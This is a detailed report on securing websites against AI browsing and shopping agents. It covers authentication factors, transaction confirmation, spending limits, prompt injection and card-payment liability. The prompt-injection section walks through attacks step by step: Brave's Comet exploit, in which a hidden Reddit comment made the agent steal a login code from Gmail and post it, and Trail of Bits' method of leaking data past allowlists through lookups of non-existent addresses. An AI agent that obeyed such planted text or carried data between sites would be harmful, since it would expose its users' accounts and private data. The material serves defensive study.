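The first half of this objection is right about some sites. Interfaces cost money to build and secure. The CFPB put the cost of its rule at up to 47 million dollars a year for banks, American Banker reports, and banks at least have few functions to cover. Some sites also stand to lose revenue. Pattison and colleagues expect agents to make it easier for users to switch between services and to avoid features designed to hold their attention. That would help users, but a site that relies on advertising or on extras added at the checkout would be paying to reduce its own income. Several large platforms have tried to keep agents out. Pattison and colleagues cite terms of service at Amazon, eBay and LinkedIn as examples of contracts that ban automated access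 or shared logins, and report that a senior product manager at X threatened to ban users who tried such agents.

American banks are a partial counterexample. They built interfaces for aggregators although no enforceable rule required it, and JPMorgan Chase and others then started charging for access. But the banks built these interfaces after years of screen scraping, when they could either give aggregators tokens or let them keep using customers' passwords. An airline that pays for disputed bookings faces a similar choice. Offering agents an interface would let it cap each loss and keep a record of what the customer approved. A news site with no payments to dispute would gain much less.

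The second half of the objection is harder to answer. Agent providers want a method that works on every site, and a browser already comes close. Users may also prefer it, since an agent in a logged-in browser doesn't need their separate approval at each site. Agents will probably switch to an interface only where it is faster or more reliable, or where it lets an agent with a suitable token skip extra proof that the page requires.

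This is a reason to start with only a few operations. The airline could offer agents three: reading a booking, quoting the price of a change, and making the change up to an approved amount. It could keep vouchers and contact details on the ordinary pages. Those pages would still need their own protection, because a thief with a stolen cookie could use them without a token.

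## What should a site check before a risky action?

When an agent works in a customer's ordinary session, the site often doesn't know who is acting or what the customer agreed to. It can still decide how much proof to require before each action.

Many sites check identity carefully at login and rarely afterwards. A site can instead judge each action by how much harm it could do and how easy it would be to reverse. Viewing last month's orders might need only the session cookie, while sending a 400-dollar camera to an unfamiliar address would call for step-up authentication, a further identity check. The site applies the same check to a person, an agent and a thief, so the protection does not depend on telling them apart.

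Whether an action can be reversed depends partly on how much time has passed. A shop can cancel a camera order until the parcel leaves the warehouse, but a thief can spend a gift card within minutes. It also depends on who can ask for the reversal. A shop can restore an old email address in seconds, but a customer who has lost control of the account may struggle to prove that the request is genuine.

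### Which second factors can an agent complete alone?

Asking for further proof provides little protection if the agent can supply it. If an agent is logged in to a shop and has access to the customer's inbox, whether it can pass a check depends mainly on where the proof is sent. For example, it could read a code sent to that inbox.

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) set rules for each kind of factor. They are written for US federal agencies, but private sites can follow them too. The rules do not mention AI agents, so the last column of this table is an inference from how each factor works.

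| Factor | NIST's position | Can the agent complete it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Emailed code or link | Barred as a second channel | Yes |
| Text message | Restricted | Not if only the phone receives it; yes if messages also appear on a computer the agent can use |
| Authenticator app | Allowed, but not phishing-resistant | Not if the app is on a separate phone; possibly if a password manager in the agent's browser produces the codes |
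| Passkey | Phishing-resistant | Normally not, if the site requires a PIN, fingerprint or face scan each time |

NIST gives three reasons for the ban on email: a password alone may open the mailbox, somebody may intercept the message on its way, and an attacker may reroute it. An agent with access to the inbox could also read the code. Sites may still email codes to confirm a new address or help a customer recover an account, so a site can follow NIST's rules and still let someone get into an account through the inbox.

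Under the same rules, a site that sends codes by text message must also offer an alternative that NIST does not restrict, and plan for when NIST no longer accepts text messages. An agent in a laptop's browser usually cannot read messages on the customer's phone, but some people have their messages copied to the laptop. NIST accepts two channels on one device only if the device does not leak information between them without the user's participation. An agent that can read both the web page and the messages breaks that condition.

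An authenticator app computes short-lived codes from a stored secret and, usually, the current time. According to NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, codes that people type in are not phishing-resistant because nothing ties them to a particular session. For the same reason, a customer who gives an agent a code cannot control which action the agent uses it for.

A passkey is a private key that signs a fresh challenge from the site. Each passkey works for only one domain, so a fake site cannot collect anything it could use at the real one. The domain restriction does not stop an agent that is already at the real site, but the PIN, fingerprint or face scan that unlocks the key can. Some passkey systems report whether the user unlocked the key this way, and NIST tells sites to count the passkey as only one factor if the user did not. A site that relies on passkeys to stop agents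 should therefore check what the passkey system reports.

Passkeys can be hard to use with cloud agents. When a user signs in on another machine with a passkey on their phone, NIST requires the two devices to be physically close, which a short-range wireless signal can establish. A cloud agent's browser runs in a data centre, too far from the customer's phone to meet this requirement. The shop would have to let the customer approve the action on their own device while the agent waits.

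None of these factors helps if an agent can use the open session to register its own passkey or phone number. NIST therefore requires anyone adding a factor to authenticate again first. They must do so at the strongest level the account supports or the level of the new factor, whichever is lower. Changing the phone number that receives codes counts as adding a factor.

### Confirming the exact transaction

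A fingerprint shows that the customer approved something, but not necessarily this order, because a passkey prompt typically names only the site. A customer who asked for a camera might unlock the passkey while a hijacked agent is buying a gift card.

An "Are you sure?" page is an even weaker check. The agent clicks "yes" as readily as it clicked "buy", whether it is following the customer's request, following a planted instruction or misreading the price. The extra click in the shop's log is not evidence that the customer agreed.

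European payment rules offer a better model, called dynamic linking. *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, a chapter of those rules, requires the payment provider to tell the payer the amount and the payee, then generate a code that is valid only for that amount and payee.

A shop could apply the same idea to its own risky actions:

1. The agent submits an order. The shop's server puts it on hold and records the exact details: the camera, the price of 400 dollars, the delivery address, an expiry time and a random number for one use.
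2. The server sends these details to the shop's app on the customer's phone, which displays them.
3. The customer reads the details and unlocks a key on the phone. The phone signs them.
4. The server checks the signature against the order it is about to carry out. If the agent has changed the address in the meantime, the check fails.

The shop should include the goods and the recipient in the signed details, as well as the amount and payee that the European rule requires. Otherwise, a hijacked agent could replace the camera with a 400-dollar gift card from the same shop, and the signed details would still match.

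The details also have to appear somewhere the agent cannot operate. The European rule requires providers to protect the integrity of the information the payer sees, from when they generate the code until the payer uses it. A confirmation in the agent's browser would not meet that standard.

One confirmation can cover several purchases. The European rule allows a single code for a batch of payments if the code is specific to the total amount and the named payees. Similarly, a customer could give one approval for a basket of goods from four sellers after the agent has finished comparing prices.

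This method protects best against a thief who doesn't have the customer's phone. It can also help the customer catch a mistaken or hijacked agent, but only if they read the screen carefully. A wrong address is easier to spot than a one-letter difference in a camera's model number.

The customer's bank may separately require them to confirm a card payment, but that check would not cover a changed email address or an order paid for with loyalty points.

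### Notices, delays and limits

Some harmful actions will get past any check. A shop can reduce the damage by telling the customer quickly and leaving them time to object.

NIST requires a site to notify the account holder whenever somebody adds a factor or recovers the account. The site must support at least two notification addresses and send the notice to all of them except, in most cases, postal addresses. It must send a postal notice if the only other address on file is the one that received the recovery code. The site must send the notice independently of the transaction and explain in it what to do if the recipient did not make the change.

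These rules are well suited to the risk from agents, because an agent with access to the customer's inbox can delete a warning before the customer reads it. But a second email address doesn't help if the customer has connected both to the same agent. A shop should send at least one notice outside email, such as through its own app or by text message.

Notices work best with a delay. When somebody changes the email address on an account, a shop could notify the old address and the phone at once, but wait two days before letting the new address reset the password. After a password change, it could hold orders to new delivery addresses for a day. A bank could delay the first large payment to a new payee, and a shop could do the same for refunds to a new card. If the customer objects during the delay, the shop should freeze the change before investigating. NIST reasons similarly that leaving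 a compromised authentication factor active usually does more harm than disabling a factor by mistake.

Delays inconvenience honest customers, including those who change their email address because a thief has taken over the old mailbox. A site could reasonably shorten the wait for customers who confirm the request with an existing passkey.

An undo period is a delay after a purchase during which the user can cancel it. The shop accepts the camera order but waits two hours before shipping it, and the notice includes a way to cancel. For a gift card, the shop would have to delay sending the code, so it would lose some customers who need a present immediately.

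Spending limits cap the loss when nobody notices a hijacked agent in time. The shop needs a daily limit as well as a limit on each order, because the agent could otherwise place ten small orders instead of one large one. Lowering a limit can take effect immediately, but raising it should require the same proof as the purchases it would allow.

Payment providers in the European Union may soon have to offer such controls. According to PYMNTS, the agreed rules require spending limits and blocking features. Berryman (2026) reports in *Two EU sites, two clocks* that the Council of the EU adopted its position on 29 October by 27 votes to none. The rules are not yet law. A card limit would protect the card at every shop, but not gift card balances or loyalty points.

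### What a useful log contains

NIST requires sites to record the date and time when somebody adds, renews or updates a factor, and recommends recording the source, such as the network address or device. For disputes over agents, the shop should also record what the customer saw and approved. An entry for the camera might look like this:

```
time:          2026-10-01 12:04:31 UTC
account:       48213        session: 7f2c
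action:        order to a new address
details:       camera, 400.00 USD, 14 Mill Lane
agent:         signed request from agent.example
token:         none
confirmation:  passkey no. 3, unlocked by user, 12:04:22
signature:     9be1...c4 over the details and a one-time number
notices:       app and email, 12:04:33
```

The signature in the confirmation line lets the shop show that somebody unlocked the customer's key to confirm this camera and this address. Without it, the entry would show only that somebody with the cookie placed an order. The signature is stronger evidence than the rest of the entry because the shop could not have produced it without the private key, which it does not have. This makes it harder for a customer to deny the order dishonestly, though they could still claim that a relative used the phone.

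The log should also keep the old value whenever somebody changes an address or phone number. Without it, the shop may not know where to send a warning or what to restore.

### Four actions at an online shop

These checks suit a shop that sells ordinary goods to customers with accounts.

| Action | Possible harm | Check |
|---|---|---|
| View orders | The agent discloses addresses and purchases, which nobody can undo | Valid session; hide full card numbers and limit bulk downloads |
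| Buy to a known address | The customer receives unwanted goods and can usually return them | Valid session within a daily spending limit; notice with a way to cancel |
| Buy to a new address | A stranger receives the goods | Confirmation on a separate device that shows goods, price and address |
| Change the email address | A thief takes over the account | Passkey, with the new address on display; notices to the old address and phone; two-day delay before the new address can reset the password |

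A site should treat gift card purchases like purchases sent to a new address, even when the code goes to the customer's own inbox, because an agent with access to that inbox can read the code and pass it on. A pharmacy should treat order history as more sensitive than it is rated in this table, since exposing a list of a customer's medicines can do serious harm.

### When is it worth asking?

The shop can also work out whether a particular order justifies a question. Let p be the probability that the customer would reject the order, L the loss if it goes through, and c the cost of asking. Without a question, the expected loss is p × L. If asking would always stop a bad order, the shop should ask when

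p × L > c, which means p > c / L.

Most of the cost of asking is likely to be lost sales. If one customer in a hundred abandons an order that would have earned the shop 50 dollars, each question costs 50 cents on average. If a bad order loses the shop 400 dollars, the threshold is 0.50 / 400 = 0.125%, so the shop should ask if it expects more than one such order in 800 to be bad.

A smaller loss raises the threshold. *Trust Me, I'm an Agent* (Birch, 2026) reports Meta's statement in October that purchases by its Muse agent averaged over 200 dollars. At a loss of 200 dollars, the threshold is 0.25%.

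No confirmation step stops every bad order. If it stops a share e of them, the condition for asking becomes p > c / (e × L). When customers catch only half of the bad orders, the threshold for a 400-dollar loss doubles to 0.25%. If the agent clicks the "are you sure?" button itself, e is close to zero and asking is never worth the cost.

By this formula, a detector too inaccurate to justify locking accounts can still be useful for deciding when to ask the customer. In the earlier example, 200 of a million sessions came from malicious agents. If every session led to a 400-dollar order, asking every time would cost 500,000 dollars and prevent at most 80,000 dollars of losses. The detector flagged 28,800 sessions, of which 190 were malicious. Asking only in those sessions would cost 14,400 dollars and prevent up to 76,000 dollars of losses.

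European payment rules contain a similar trade-off. Under *Exemptions from Strong Customer Authentication*, a payment provider may skip the extra proof for a payment if its fraud rate is low enough, the amount is below a limit, and a real-time check finds nothing suspicious. A draft table by the European Banking Authority (EBA, 2017) set the maximum fraud rate for online card payments at 0.13% for amounts up to 100 euros, 0.06% up to 250 euros and 0.01% up to 500 euros. The EBA has since confirmed the 0.13% rate under the final rules.

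For a payment of about 400, the European maximum is less than a tenth of the 0.125% in the example. The figures are not directly comparable, because the European rate describes a provider's whole record and p describes a single order. Still, the gap suggests that 50 cents may be a high estimate of what a question costs, or that regulators count harms that a shop would leave out. A shop that ignores its customers' losses will ask too rarely.

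Small shops will find p hard to estimate. At the threshold, a shop with 2,000 orders of this size a year would expect two or three bad ones, too few to distinguish a rate of 0.1% from 0.2%. Such a shop is better off with fixed rules for each type of action, as in the table.

### Do confirmations defeat the purpose of an agent?

People use shopping agents to save effort, and confirmation prompts take away some of that benefit. Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge in *Mind the Web* (2025) that stronger protections often reduce the autonomy that makes web agents valuable. Frequent prompts may also stop being effective. The Frontier Model Forum supports confirmation before high-stakes or irreversible actions, but warns that if people click through passively, the result may be only an illusion of oversight.

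Attackers have already exploited tired users by sending request after request to a victim's phone until the victim approves one to stop the annoyance, which NIST calls an "authentication fatigue" attack. NIST therefore no longer accepts a method in which users compare two codes and press "approve", and instead requires them to transfer a code between the web page and the phone. With agents, entering the page's code on the phone seems better than the reverse, because the customer then finishes on the phone, which displays the order.

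This is evidence that fatigue happens, but neither NIST nor the Forum says how often people approve requests without reading them, so the right number of prompts for shopping agents is a matter of judgement. A shop could check its own records to see how quickly customers approve. If most do so within a second, they are probably not reading the address.

The objection is a strong argument against prompting customers about everything, because each unnecessary prompt makes them less likely to read the next one, which lowers e for the orders that matter. It is much weaker against the rules in the table, under which a customer who usually ships to the same address would rarely see a prompt. The agent can still search, compare and fill in the forms, which is most of the work.

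Asking for confirmation works poorly when the customer is away, for example when an agent waits for a price to fall and buys at three in the morning. A scoped token would let the customer approve the purchase in advance. Without one, the shop can accept an order to a known address and give the customer a few hours to cancel. If the order is for a gift card or goes to a new address, the shop should wait for the customer's reply, even if the offer expires first.

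## Can a site's own pages turn an agent against its user?

A site's own pages can turn an agent against its user because most sites display text that their operators did not write, such as reviews, messages and adverts. If a stranger plants an instruction in that text, an agent that reads the page may follow it while logged in as the user. The attack can work even if the operator is honest and the site has no ordinary security flaws.

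### How a review becomes an instruction

Prompt injection is possible because the user's request and the page reach the model as a single sequence of text. Providers mark where the page begins and train the model to give the user's request priority. This makes the model less likely to follow instructions on the page, but according to Google Chrome's guidance for agent developers (2026), nothing inside the model can guarantee that it won't.

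Suppose a customer asks an agent which of two cameras is better for travel. The agent opens a shop's page and reads forty reviews. Between remarks about battery life, one reviewer has written that any software reading the review should include the customer's home address in a question to the seller. A person would find this strange and ignore it, but a model may treat it as part of the task.

Attacks that look like help work better than direct commands. In experiments from June 2025, Shapira and colleagues disguised instructions as system notices or as tips for getting a more complete answer. OpenAI's Operator, an early cloud agent, was less likely to warn the user when the planted text was worded as a recommendation than when it was worded as an order.

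Attackers can also hide the text from people, for example by printing it in white on a white background or placing it inside an image. Avoiding disreputable sites offers little protection. Lawrence (2025), who works on Microsoft's service for blocking dangerous sites, points out in *AI Injection Attacks* that many "known good" sites contain comments, adverts and snippets from elsewhere.

### How an agent carries data between sites

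Browsers enforce the same-origin rule, which prevents a script from one origin from reading data from another. An origin is the combination of protocol, host name and port in a web address, so a shop and a bank have different origins. If a customer is logged in to a bank and opens a malicious page in a second tab, that page can make the browser send the bank a request but cannot read the reply.

An agent operates the browser from outside the pages, much as a person does. It can read the bank's page and then type what it read into a form on the malicious page. The browser's rule against one site's page reading another's doesn't prevent this, because the agent carries the information between them.

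Chaikin and Sahib, in *Agentic Browser Security*, demonstrated this in 2025 with Perplexity's Comet. They work for Brave, which makes a competing browser. Their attack had five steps:

1. A user opened a Reddit post and asked Comet to summarise it. One comment contained instructions behind a spoiler tag, which conceals text until the reader clicks.
2. Comet followed the instructions to the user's Perplexity account page and copied the email address.
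3. It began a new login with that address, using a variant of Perplexity's domain name to which the existing session did not apply. Perplexity emailed a one-time code.
4. Comet opened Gmail, where the user was already logged in, and read the code.
5. It posted the address and the code in a reply to the Reddit comment. The attacker could now take over the account.

The user did nothing after asking for the summary. The attacker used Reddit both to reach the agent and to get the data out, without breaking into the site.

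Brave reported the flaw on 25 July 2025. Perplexity's first fix, two days later, was incomplete. A test on 13 August suggested that a further fix had worked. After publishing their findings on 20 August, however, Chaikin and Sahib found that similar attacks were still possible and reported the problem again. Brave disclosed more flaws in Comet and other browsers that October, and Willison (2025) could not tell from Brave's account whether the browsers' makers had fixed them. Sahib writes in *Prompt injections in agentic browsers* that OpenAI adopted several of Brave's recommendations in its Atlas browser.

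### Two older attacks that sites had to stop

Web developers have faced similar problems. In cross-site scripting, an attacker posts a comment that contains code. If the site copies the comment into its page unchanged, every visitor's browser runs the code as if the site had written it. In cross-site request forgery, a malicious page makes a visitor's browser send a request, such as a money transfer, to a site where the visitor is logged in. The browser attaches the session cookie, so the request looks like the visitor's own.

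A third party carries out both attacks, but sites had to change to stop them. Sites counter scripting by converting the special characters in users' text so that browsers display any code in it instead of running it. Many also send browsers a Content Security Policy, which lists the scripts that may run. Sites counter forgery by putting an unpredictable value in each form and rejecting any request that lacks it. Browser makers helped too, and Lawrence mentions filters against scripting that Microsoft and Google built into their browsers.

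None of these defences stops prompt injection. A site can neutralise code because code depends on particular characters, such as angle brackets, but an instruction in English uses the same characters as any other sentence. The unpredictable value in a form doesn't help either, because the agent opens the real form and submits it with the correct value.

### What researchers made agents do

Shapira and colleagues built a travel website with a comment section, planted instructions in the comments, and gave four agents ordinary tasks such as summarising a page. They demonstrated nine kinds of harm. An agent in the user's browser joined a video call with the camera on and revealed a Facebook password that the browser had filled in. They tested one open-source agent 20 times for each combination of attack and model, and the attacks succeeded in 80% to 100% of attempts.

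Operator was harder to exploit because it usually asked before submitting anything, but it did post an embarrassing comment when the user had asked it to handle the task "end-to-end" and gone for coffee. The models in these tests are long out of date, and the researchers sometimes reworded an attack until it worked, so the percentages are weak evidence about today's agents.

*Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, published by the security company Trail of Bits in January 2026, reports tests of several browsers with built-in agents. It divides the agent's surroundings into four trust zones: the conversation with the agent, the outside servers that run the model, the sites where the user has private data, and the rest of the internet. Harm occurs when data moves between zones without adequate checks, which can happen in four ways.

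| Trail of Bits' name | What moves | Example from the tests |
|---|---|---|
| INJECTION | Outside text enters the conversation | A PDF made the agent give false answers |
| CTX_IN | Private data enters the conversation | The agent read the user's name on a logged-in page |
| REV_CTX_IN | Data from the conversation changes the user's sites or browser | The agent logged the user in to the attacker's account |
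| CTX_OUT | Data leaves the conversation in a request | The agent opened a web address that contained the user's name |

An attacker who combines INJECTION, CTX_IN and CTX_OUT can steal data from a site they cannot enter. The researchers also got past lists of permitted sites by having the agent request a non-existent address that contained the stolen word, under a permitted domain. The request failed, but anyone monitoring the unencrypted address lookup could read the word.

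In one attack that stayed within a single site, the researchers sent an Instagram user a direct message containing instructions. When the user asked for a summary of the latest message, the agent collected contact names or pieces of other conversations and leaked them. If the agent could operate the page, it could send this data back through Instagram's own chat.

Trail of Bits showed that the attacks were possible but published no success rates. It did not name the browsers, because their makers declined to coordinate disclosure, and its tests do not show whether anyone has fixed the flaws.

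One proposed defence is a same-origin rule for agents. An agent that has read nothing from outside may send requests anywhere. After reading one origin it may contact only that origin, and after reading two or more it may send no requests at all. The rule would have stopped the Comet attack, but it would also stop a flight rebooking in which the agent reads the customer's email and then uses the airline's site.

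Google chose a looser rule for Chrome's agent. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a separate check, shielded from web content, that decides which origins are relevant to the task. The full design lets the agent read some of these origins and click or type only on others, though the first version kept a single list. With both the inbox and the airline on the list, the agent could do the rebooking, but planted text could still make it carry data from one to the other. Neither rule would prevent the theft through Instagram's chat, because the data never left Instagram.

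### Success rates in 2026

Current agents resist these attacks much better than agents did in 2025, at least in their makers' tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published on 1 September with Claude Fable 5.1, reports on 110 browser scenarios with ten attempts at each. "Auto mode" adds software that inspects what the agent reads and blocks dangerous actions.

| Model | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Scenarios with a success, no safeguards | Scenarios with a success, auto mode |
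|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.09% | 7 of 110 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.28% | 2 of 110 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.04% | 18 of 110 | 1 |

The attack's success depended heavily on the scenario. All 29 of Fable 5.1's failures came from ten scenarios, in which the attack worked in 29 of 100 attempts. If failures had been equally likely in every scenario, about 26 scenarios would have had at least one. For a shop, this means most planted reviews would achieve nothing, while a few might hijack a large share of the agents that read them.

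The zeros need some caution because, even if the scenarios were a fair sample of real attacks, no successes in 110 would be compatible with a true success rate of nearly 3%. The attacks were also developed against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and not adapted to the newer ones. In coding tasks, where an automated attacker had practised on the test scenarios, 12.8% of attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded despite safeguards, and 36 of 40 scenarios had at least one success. Anthropic considers this attacker stronger than a realistic one because it had 200 attempts at each scenario.

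Agents also differ widely in how often attacks on them succeed. The same document includes a test by the security company Gray Swan, which covers coding, tools and graphical interfaces. Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1, 9.2% against the best model from another company, and between 24% and 53% against most of the rest. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of indirect injections in the company's own test, but this figure is not comparable with Anthropic's because the attacks were different. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of office tasks by the security vendor PromptArmor, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider.

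A customer who chooses a resistant model may not always get that model. In Anthropic's browser test, 21 of the 29 failures recorded for Fable 5.1 occurred after the system had switched the session to an older model.

### Chrome's guidance for sites that offer tools

WebMCP lets a page offer named tools, such as "get reviews" or "place order", to an agent so that the agent doesn't have to work out which button to press. Chrome (2026) describes it as a proposed standard that may still change. Sites can test it in a public trial that began with Chrome 149.

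Tools give an attacker two ways in. A malicious site can hide instructions in a tool's name or description, and an honest site's tool can return a stranger's text. The guidance for sites from Chrome (2026), last updated on 1 September, asks them to label each tool. A shop might do so as follows:

| Label | Purpose | "Get reviews" | "Place order" |
|---|---|---|---|
| untrustedContentHint | Marks output that includes other people's text | Yes | Only if it returns text such as a seller's notes |
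| readOnlyHint | Marks a tool that changes nothing | Yes | No |
| consequentialHint | Marks a serious or irreversible action, so that the agent or browser can ask the user | No | Yes |
| exposedTo | Lists other sites that may use the tool | Leave out | Leave out |

Leaving out the last label is the safe choice because other websites cannot see or use a site's tools by default. Adverts loaded in a frame from another origin also cannot register their own tools unless the site permits it.

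Chrome also recommends limiting a tool's description to 500 characters and each output to 1,500. Its stated reason is to avoid triggering agents' own safety limits, but short outputs also leave less room for an attack. The shop's review tool could return a few reviews at a time, or just star ratings when the customer asks only about quality.

The labels help only if the agent's developer has built it to treat marked text with suspicion and to ask the user before taking marked actions. A malicious site can also omit the labels.

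### What a site can do, and why filters are not enough

On ordinary pages, a site operator can start by separating strangers' text from its own. Serving adverts in a frame from another origin helps with Chrome's agent, which is designed to exclude unrelated frames from what the model receives. Keeping reviews and messages off the checkout and account pages also removes some opportunities for attack, but an agent that read a planted review earlier still has it in context at checkout.

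Removing hidden text takes little effort and is worth doing. The shop can delete invisible characters, concealed page code and any styling from reviews, so that agents and people read the same words. Other customers can then notice and report an attack. These deletions would not have removed the Reddit comment, because it was hidden by a spoiler tag, which is a normal feature on that site.

Filters that look for planted instructions face a harder problem. Shapira and colleagues note that attackers can reword the instructions or make them fit the user's task. Honest reviews also contain instructions, such as advice to buy the larger battery, so a strict filter would delete useful text. Some attacks contain no instructions. Kim and colleagues describe attackers who supply false data, such as altered payment details, for an agent to treat as genuine.

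An attacker can also keep trying. If a filter catches 95% of planted reviews and each attempt is independent, the chance that it catches all 20 versions of a review is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The attacker has about a 64% chance of getting at least one through. A filter is still useful against copied attacks, as long as the shop's other protections don't depend on it.

For risky actions, requiring proof from outside the page, such as approval on the customer's phone, is still the most reliable protection. It doesn't protect data that the agent can read, so the shop should also show less of that data, for instance only part of an address. If the shop records which sessions loaded each review, it can warn the affected customers when it finds a planted review.

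### Is it the browser maker's job or the site's?

Chaikin and Sahib argue that browser makers must build strong defences before releasing agents with such powers. Only the agent's software has both the user's request and the proposed action, so only it can compare the two. Chrome's agent does this with a second model, which approves or rejects each action without reading the page. Trail of Bits also recommends research designs that use two models. One plans from the user's request alone, and the other reads untrusted text but has no power to act. A website cannot add such a design to a visitor's agent.

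Search Engine Journal's *The WebMCP Tools You Expose To Agents Can Be Used To Hijack* takes the opposite view. It argues that a site that offers tools opens a new route for attacks, and it tells site owners that closing it is "your job, not the agent's". It compares labelling text written by strangers to cleaning up form input, which became a routine part of building a site.

That comparison is fair for the site's own tools but goes too far as a general rule. Chrome's guidance gives agent developers many duties too, including limiting which sites an agent may visit during a task. An agent also has to be safe on pages whose owners label nothing and on pages that attackers own. The companies that make agents therefore have the main duty to stop them from obeying pages and from carrying data between sites.

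The operator is still responsible for what happens on its own site, as in the Instagram attack. It decides who can send text to whom, how much private data a session displays and which actions need further proof. It is also the only party that can delete a planted review for every agent at once. Waiting for browser makers to solve the problem would be risky. Lawrence expects competition to push them towards more powerful and less restricted agents.

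## Who pays when an agent's purchase is disputed?

If a customer disputes an online card purchase as fraud, the shop usually pays, unless the customer's bank confirmed who was buying. It is less clear who pays when the customer authorised an agent to shop and the agent bought the wrong thing. In the United States, that customer may have no legal claim against the bank.

### Who normally bears fraud in online sales

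A card payment involves five parties. The customer pays the merchant, the issuer is the bank that gave the customer the card, and the acquirer collects the money for the merchant. A network such as Visa or Mastercard connects the issuer and the acquirer and sets rules for both. According to Mastercard's *Chargebacks Made Simple Guide* (2023), a payment starts when the customer gives the merchant the card details. The acquirer then asks the network to find the issuer, which approves or declines the payment.

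A customer who objects to a payment complains to the issuer. If the issuer accepts the complaint, it takes the money back from the acquirer, which takes it from the merchant. This reversal is called a chargeback, and the merchant can contest it with evidence such as a delivery record. The issuer must give a reason that the network recognises, such as fraud. Mastercard's *Chargeback Guide Merchant Edition* (2023) also lists goods that never arrived and goods that were defective or not as described.

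Chargebacks cost merchants more than the lost sale. Mastercard's *What's the true cost of a chargeback for businesses?* (2025) puts the average at $128 in outside fees and internal costs, while a US bank spends about $9 or $10 on each dispute.

In online sales, the merchant normally bears the loss from fraud because it accepted a card number without seeing the card. Liability for fraud usually moves to the card issuer if the issuer authenticates the customer through 3-D Secure, a system for checking the cardholder's identity during an online purchase. The merchant is still liable for other complaints, such as a parcel that never arrived.

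### Why an agent's purchase does not fit the categories

Card networks sort payments by who starts them. In a customer-initiated payment, the cardholder takes part at the moment of purchase. In a merchant-initiated payment, such as a monthly subscription, the merchant charges a stored card with permission the cardholder gave earlier. The merchant must use a reference number to link each later charge to the original, authenticated payment.

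Suppose a customer tells an agent to buy a certain tent from any shop that offers it for less than 200 dollars. Two weeks later, the agent finds one and buys it while the customer is asleep, so the payment isn't customer-initiated in the usual sense. It isn't merchant-initiated either, because there may be no earlier payment to that shop to link it to. The law firm FBT Gibbons analysed how card rules apply to agents and found no network category for such a purchase.

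During a 3-D Secure checkout, the issuer's server receives up to 150 pieces of data about the device, the connection and the customer's behaviour. If the data look normal, the server approves the customer without interrupting the purchase. Otherwise it issues a challenge, such as a request for a texted code or a fingerprint. A cloud agent's requests come from a data centre, and nobody is typing or touching a screen, so the server challenges it. FBT Gibbons concludes that the agent cannot respond, so the purchase fails.

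This conclusion does not hold for every agent. A local agent uses the customer's own device, so its data may look normal, and a customer who is present can answer the challenge. If the issuer emails its codes, an agent with access to the inbox could answer the challenge alone. The issuer might then bear the fraud risk because of a confirmation that the customer never gave. 3-D Secure is most likely to stop an unattended cloud agent, even one that the customer sent.

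Merchants have two partial workarounds. They can request authentication while the cardholder is away, but only by linking the payment to an earlier one that the cardholder authenticated. There is also an exemption for certain corporate cards, but it doesn't help with personal purchases. According to FBT Gibbons, approval rates vary considerably because issuers apply their own standards.

### What the new protocols let a merchant prove

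Payment and technology companies have designed several protocols for agents' purchases. Each gives the merchant different evidence.

| Protocol | Evidence for the merchant | What the evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | Signatures covering the agent, the customer and the payment details | Which product the customer wanted |
| Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) | A purchase approval, or a set of conditions, signed by the customer | Whether the customer read it carefully and whether vague conditions were met |
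| Agentic Commerce Protocol, from Stripe and OpenAI | A payment token valid for one merchant and one total | What the customer told the agent |
| Mastercard's Agent Pay | A payment token linked to a registered agent | What the customer told the agent |

Visa developed the Trusted Agent Protocol with Cloudflare and announced it in October 2025. Under the protocol, an agent sends the merchant three things. The first is a recognition signature, which shows that Visa has approved the agent, much as a Web Bot Auth signature shows which provider's key signed a request. The second links the agent to a customer the merchant already knows. The third contains a signed hash, a short code computed from the payment credentials, which lets the merchant detect any change to them.

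FBT Gibbons adds that the protocol rejects a payment outside the customer's limits before the issuer authorises it. The three items do not contain those limits, so they must come from elsewhere in the system. Visa says its wider platform for agents, Visa Intelligent Commerce, includes controls within the network and purchase instructions that the customer has approved. Such controls could stop a purchase that costs too much, but they would probably not stop the purchase of a wrong product at an acceptable price.

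AP2 provides the most detailed evidence of what the customer wanted. When the customer is present, a purchase works as follows:

1. The agent puts together a cart. The merchant signs it and so commits to supplying those goods at that price.
2. A "trusted surface", a screen meant to obtain the customer's informed consent, displays the final cart and the payment method. The customer approves them and authenticates.
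3. This creates a signed Checkout Mandate that lists the goods. The merchant keeps it as evidence in case of a dispute.
4. A separate Payment Mandate authorises the payment, and the network and issuer may receive it too. Any of the parties can still demand a 3-D Secure challenge, which the customer completes on a trusted surface.

If the customer will be away, the agent first repeats its understanding of the task. The customer then authenticates and signs an "open" mandate, which contains conditions instead of a finished cart. The agent closes the mandate when it finds a purchase that meets the conditions. A merchant that isn't sure what the customer wants can require the customer to return and confirm. Earlier descriptions of AP2 use the names Intent Mandate and Cart Mandate.

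AP2 is meant to supply evidence that helps card networks decide who is liable. A signed mandate gives the merchant a right to keep the money only if the network's rules recognise it.

The Agentic Commerce Protocol focuses on limiting the damage an agent can do. The AI model never receives the card number, and the payment token works only at the chosen merchant and for the cart total, so a hijacked agent could not reuse it at another shop. But the token would still be valid if the cart contained the wrong product.

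Mastercard's design requires the least work from merchants. Digital Transactions reports that Mastercard registers and verifies each agent, then gives it "agentic tokens" that make its payments traceable. The agent can enter a token and a changing verification code in the card fields of an ordinary checkout form, so the merchant doesn't need new software. Mastercard said in September 2025 that all its US cardholders would be able to use agent payments before that year's holiday season.

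All four protocols provide this evidence only if the agent uses them. If an agent instead clicks "buy" in a logged-in account with a stored card, the merchant has none of it.

### What the networks' rules provided in 2026

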